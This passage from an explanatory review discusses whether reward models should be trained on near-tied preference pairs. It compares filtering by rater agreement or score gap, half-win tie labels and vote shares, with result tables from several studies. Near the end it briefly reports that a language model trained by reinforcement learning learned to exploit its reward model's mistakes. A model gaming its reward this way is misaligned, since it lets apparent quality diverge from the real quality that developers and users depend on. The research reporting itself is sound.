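Wang and colleagues removed the near-zero pairs because they thought these uncertain preferences might add noise to training. Their best reward model, which also learned from ratings of individual responses, scored 94.1% on RewardBench, a benchmark where a reward model must score the better of two responses higher. It led more than 140 other models in October 2024. A small, heavily filtered dataset can evidently train a strong reward model, but we can't tell from that score alone whether the model would have done better or worse with the close pairs included.

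### Training on different levels of agreement

In 2023, Gooding and Mansoor directly compared reward models trained on data with different levels of agreement. They drew four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from the Reddit summary pairs that had more than one vote. One set had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one had a range of levels, and one was random. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly drawn pairs. The set with a range of levels gave the most accurate model, and the lowest-agreement set gave clearly the worst.

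They also compared each model's scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives rank correlations for the best version of each model, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Training set | Coherence | Consistency with the source | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Range of levels | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
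| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Training on the highest-agreement set gave the best factual consistency, but it did much worse on coherence and relevance than training on a set with a range of agreement levels. Training on pairs that everyone agrees on seems to improve some aspects of quality more than others.

The advantage of a deliberate range over a random draw is doubtful. Gooding and Mansoor acknowledge that the two sets were similar, because few pairs had repeated votes to choose from. The failure of the lowest-agreement set is easier to explain. Ordinary reward-model training requires one summary in each pair to be marked as preferred, and for a pair like the road trip, with 11 votes each way, that choice is arbitrary.

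Gooding and Mansoor suggest that developers generate and label obvious pairs automatically and have people label only the difficult ones. If a developer did this, agreement between human raters would fall, even if the training data as a whole improved.

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering the same data generally made reward models less accurate. Dropping low-confidence labels lowered accuracy, and leaving out the raters who agreed less often didn't help. One likely reason is that filtering leaves less data. In their experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, so if a filter discards half the pairs, cleaner labels have to raise accuracy by about that much to make up for the lost data.

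### Filtering by a reward model's score gap

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reached the opposite conclusion. They argue that a single vote on a 55–45 pair trains the model as if everyone preferred the winner, and that this error shrinks as p approaches 1. More votes would also reduce the error, but they calculate that estimating p to within ten points can take 97 votes for one pair.

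They trained an initial reward model on roughly 120,000 of Anthropic's public comparisons and used its scores to measure the gap between the two responses in each pair. They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps and used those reward models to train language models. GPT-4 compared each language model's answers with the preferred responses in the test data. The table shows how often the language model won and, for the two kinds of subset, gives the best result among sizes from 40% to 90% of the data.

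| Language model | All pairs | Random subset | Largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |

Each figure comes from 512 comparisons and has a standard error of about 2 points. Picking the best of several subsets somewhat inflates the gains over the full data, but the gains for Llama 2 and Mistral are too large for chance alone to explain. Performance generally fell again when Lin and colleagues kept less than about half the data. They attribute this drop to the reward model learning too simple a preference.

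The reward models themselves were no more accurate at predicting people's choices in the test set, but their "calibrated accuracy" rose. This is the average probability that a reward model assigns to the response people preferred, and overstating the favorite's probability raises it. A model that assigned exactly p on every pair would score only A, the rate at which two raters agree, while a model that gave the favorite a probability of 1 on every pair would score M, the accuracy ceiling. A higher score after filtering may therefore mean only that the model's probabilities have become more extreme.

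The filter may have removed labeling mistakes as well as near ties. Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 512 of the training pairs 12 times each. It matched the dataset's labels 83% of the time for pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time for pairs with the smallest. Reward models trained only on small-gap pairs were also less than 50% accurate. If the small-gap pairs were all exact ties, both figures should be close to 50%, so some of the labels may have been backwards. A wrong label on an obvious pair could produce a small gap, because the initial reward model also trained on that label, which would have pulled the two scores together. The gains in the table could come from removing such errors.

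### When small gaps help

Qi and colleagues recommend keeping the *smallest* gaps, but they measure the gap differently. They take a preference-trained language model and calculate how much that training changed the log probability of each response. The difference between the two changes is the pair's implicit reward gap. They kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps in each of four datasets and trained new models on them.

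Reward models trained on these subsets beat those trained on a random 10% by 1 to 4 points on RewardBench. They came within about 2 points of models trained on all the data, and beat them on one of the four datasets. On the Skywork dataset, though, accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 83.5% with all the pairs to 61.4% with the selected ones.

However, most of the selected pairs were probably not near ties. Qi and colleagues rank gaps by their signed value, so the smallest gaps are large negative numbers, where the language model strongly favors the response that the dataset lists as worse. If the model ranks at least a tenth of all pairs opposite to their labels, which seems likely, then every selected pair is one of them. Three of the four datasets also have automatic labels, including UltraFeedback, which pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. People might find many of these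 pairs easy to judge.

In *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain how both kinds of filtering can work. They take the absolute gap between a separate reward model's scores for a pair's two responses, then subtract the absolute implicit reward gap of the model in training. A pair ranks highly if the reward model scores the two responses very differently but the model in training barely distinguishes them. Training on the top 40% of pairs by this measure worked better than selecting by either gap alone. A true near tie should rank low, since a good reward model would give its two responses similar scores.

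A small score gap isn't a reliable sign of a near tie. *Less is More* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between implicit gaps and the gaps from a separate reward model. Even pairs chosen for their large gap under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another with similar benchmark results. Of the filtering experiments here, only Gooding and Mansoor's used several people's votes to decide which pairs were close.

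### Tests made of easy pairs

A test set without near ties can make filtering them out of the training data look better than it is. Suppose a reward model trained on all the data is right on 90% of clear pairs and matches 55% of individual votes on near ties, while a model trained without near ties scores 92% and 50%. If 40% of the test pairs are near ties, the model trained on all the data scores higher overall, at 76.0% to 75.2%. If the test has only clear pairs, it scores lower, at 90% to 92%.

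Qi and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both relied on RewardBench, but many of its pairs have a clear winner by design, such as correct code paired with incorrect code. This makes it a poor test of what a model loses when its developer discards close pairs. Gooding and Mansoor's test set is better because its pairs were drawn at random. Lin and colleagues also tested on random pairs and found no gain in accuracy on them.

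Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only high-confidence labels. If they also evaluated their filters using only those labels, the test should have favored filtering, which makes filtering's poor results more convincing.

### What a near tie can teach

A reward model should give equal scores to two equally good responses, and it can learn this from near-tied pairs. How much it learns depends on how the developer records the raters' votes.

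In Bradley–Terry training, each vote raises the winner's score relative to the loser's, in proportion to one minus the probability the model already gives the winner. If the two scores are equal, that factor is one half, whether the pair is an exact tie or has an obvious winner. When a tied pair has many votes, the opposing votes cancel out, but a single vote has nothing to offset it, so the model can keep reducing its training error by moving the scores further apart.

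If the developer records a tie as half a win for each side, training moves the pair's two scores toward each other until they are equal. Single votes can have the same effect on average, but with much more noise. A hundred similar tied pairs with one vote each would split 50–50, give or take 5 percentage points. A large model may also memorize the winner of each pair instead of learning what the pairs have in common. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that ordinary Bradley–Terry training often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, and that a training method with an explicit tie outcome keeps those gaps near zero.

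Liu, Pan and colleagues tested half-win labels in their work on ordinal feedback. They trained reward models on 32,768 pairs labeled by a larger reward model and varied the share of ties. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

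Replacing three quarters of the clear pairs with ties barely changed accuracy. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that some ties help, and that dropping them would be worse because it leaves less data. But they kept the total number of pairs fixed, so the comparison doesn't show what the ties contribute. That would also require training a model on the 8,192 clear pairs alone, which might have done just as well.

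The clearer benefit was in the predicted probabilities. The Llama model's average error against the larger model's probabilities, measured by cross-entropy, was 1.04 with no ties and 0.33 with 25% ties. Always predicting 50% would score 0.69, so without ties the model did worse than that baseline, even though it usually picked the right winner.

Keeping ties doesn't always matter. *RENEW* (2026) trains models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games, using comparisons between predictions. When two predictions were equally accurate, the researchers either dropped the pair or recorded half a win for each. The differences between the two methods were small and inconsistent across three games.

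Two edits of an image can tie overall because one follows the instructions better and the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025) replaces each such tie with two training examples that name opposite winners. For a model that gives each image a single score, this is equivalent to a half-win label with double weight, because the two examples' effects on the scores cancel when the scores are equal. The two examples can teach the model more than that label only if it scores the two qualities separately.

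When several people have judged a pair, a developer can record the share of votes for each response instead of a single winner. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared vote shares with majority labels on datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer3. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, majority labels gave a higher score on the RewardBench benchmark (75.9% vs. 71.7%) but a lower one on PPE-P (57.1% vs. 59.3%). On HelpSteer3, vote shares did slightly better on both benchmarks. Majority labels also tended to make the predicted probabilities less reliable.

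The difference was larger when Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning. With majority labels, the quality of its answers soon fell as it learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Quality held up better with the ordinary reward model trained on vote shares, though they measured it with another reward model rather than human ratings. Even with vote shares, an ordinary reward model learns to score two responses equally whether raters are indifferent or firmly split.
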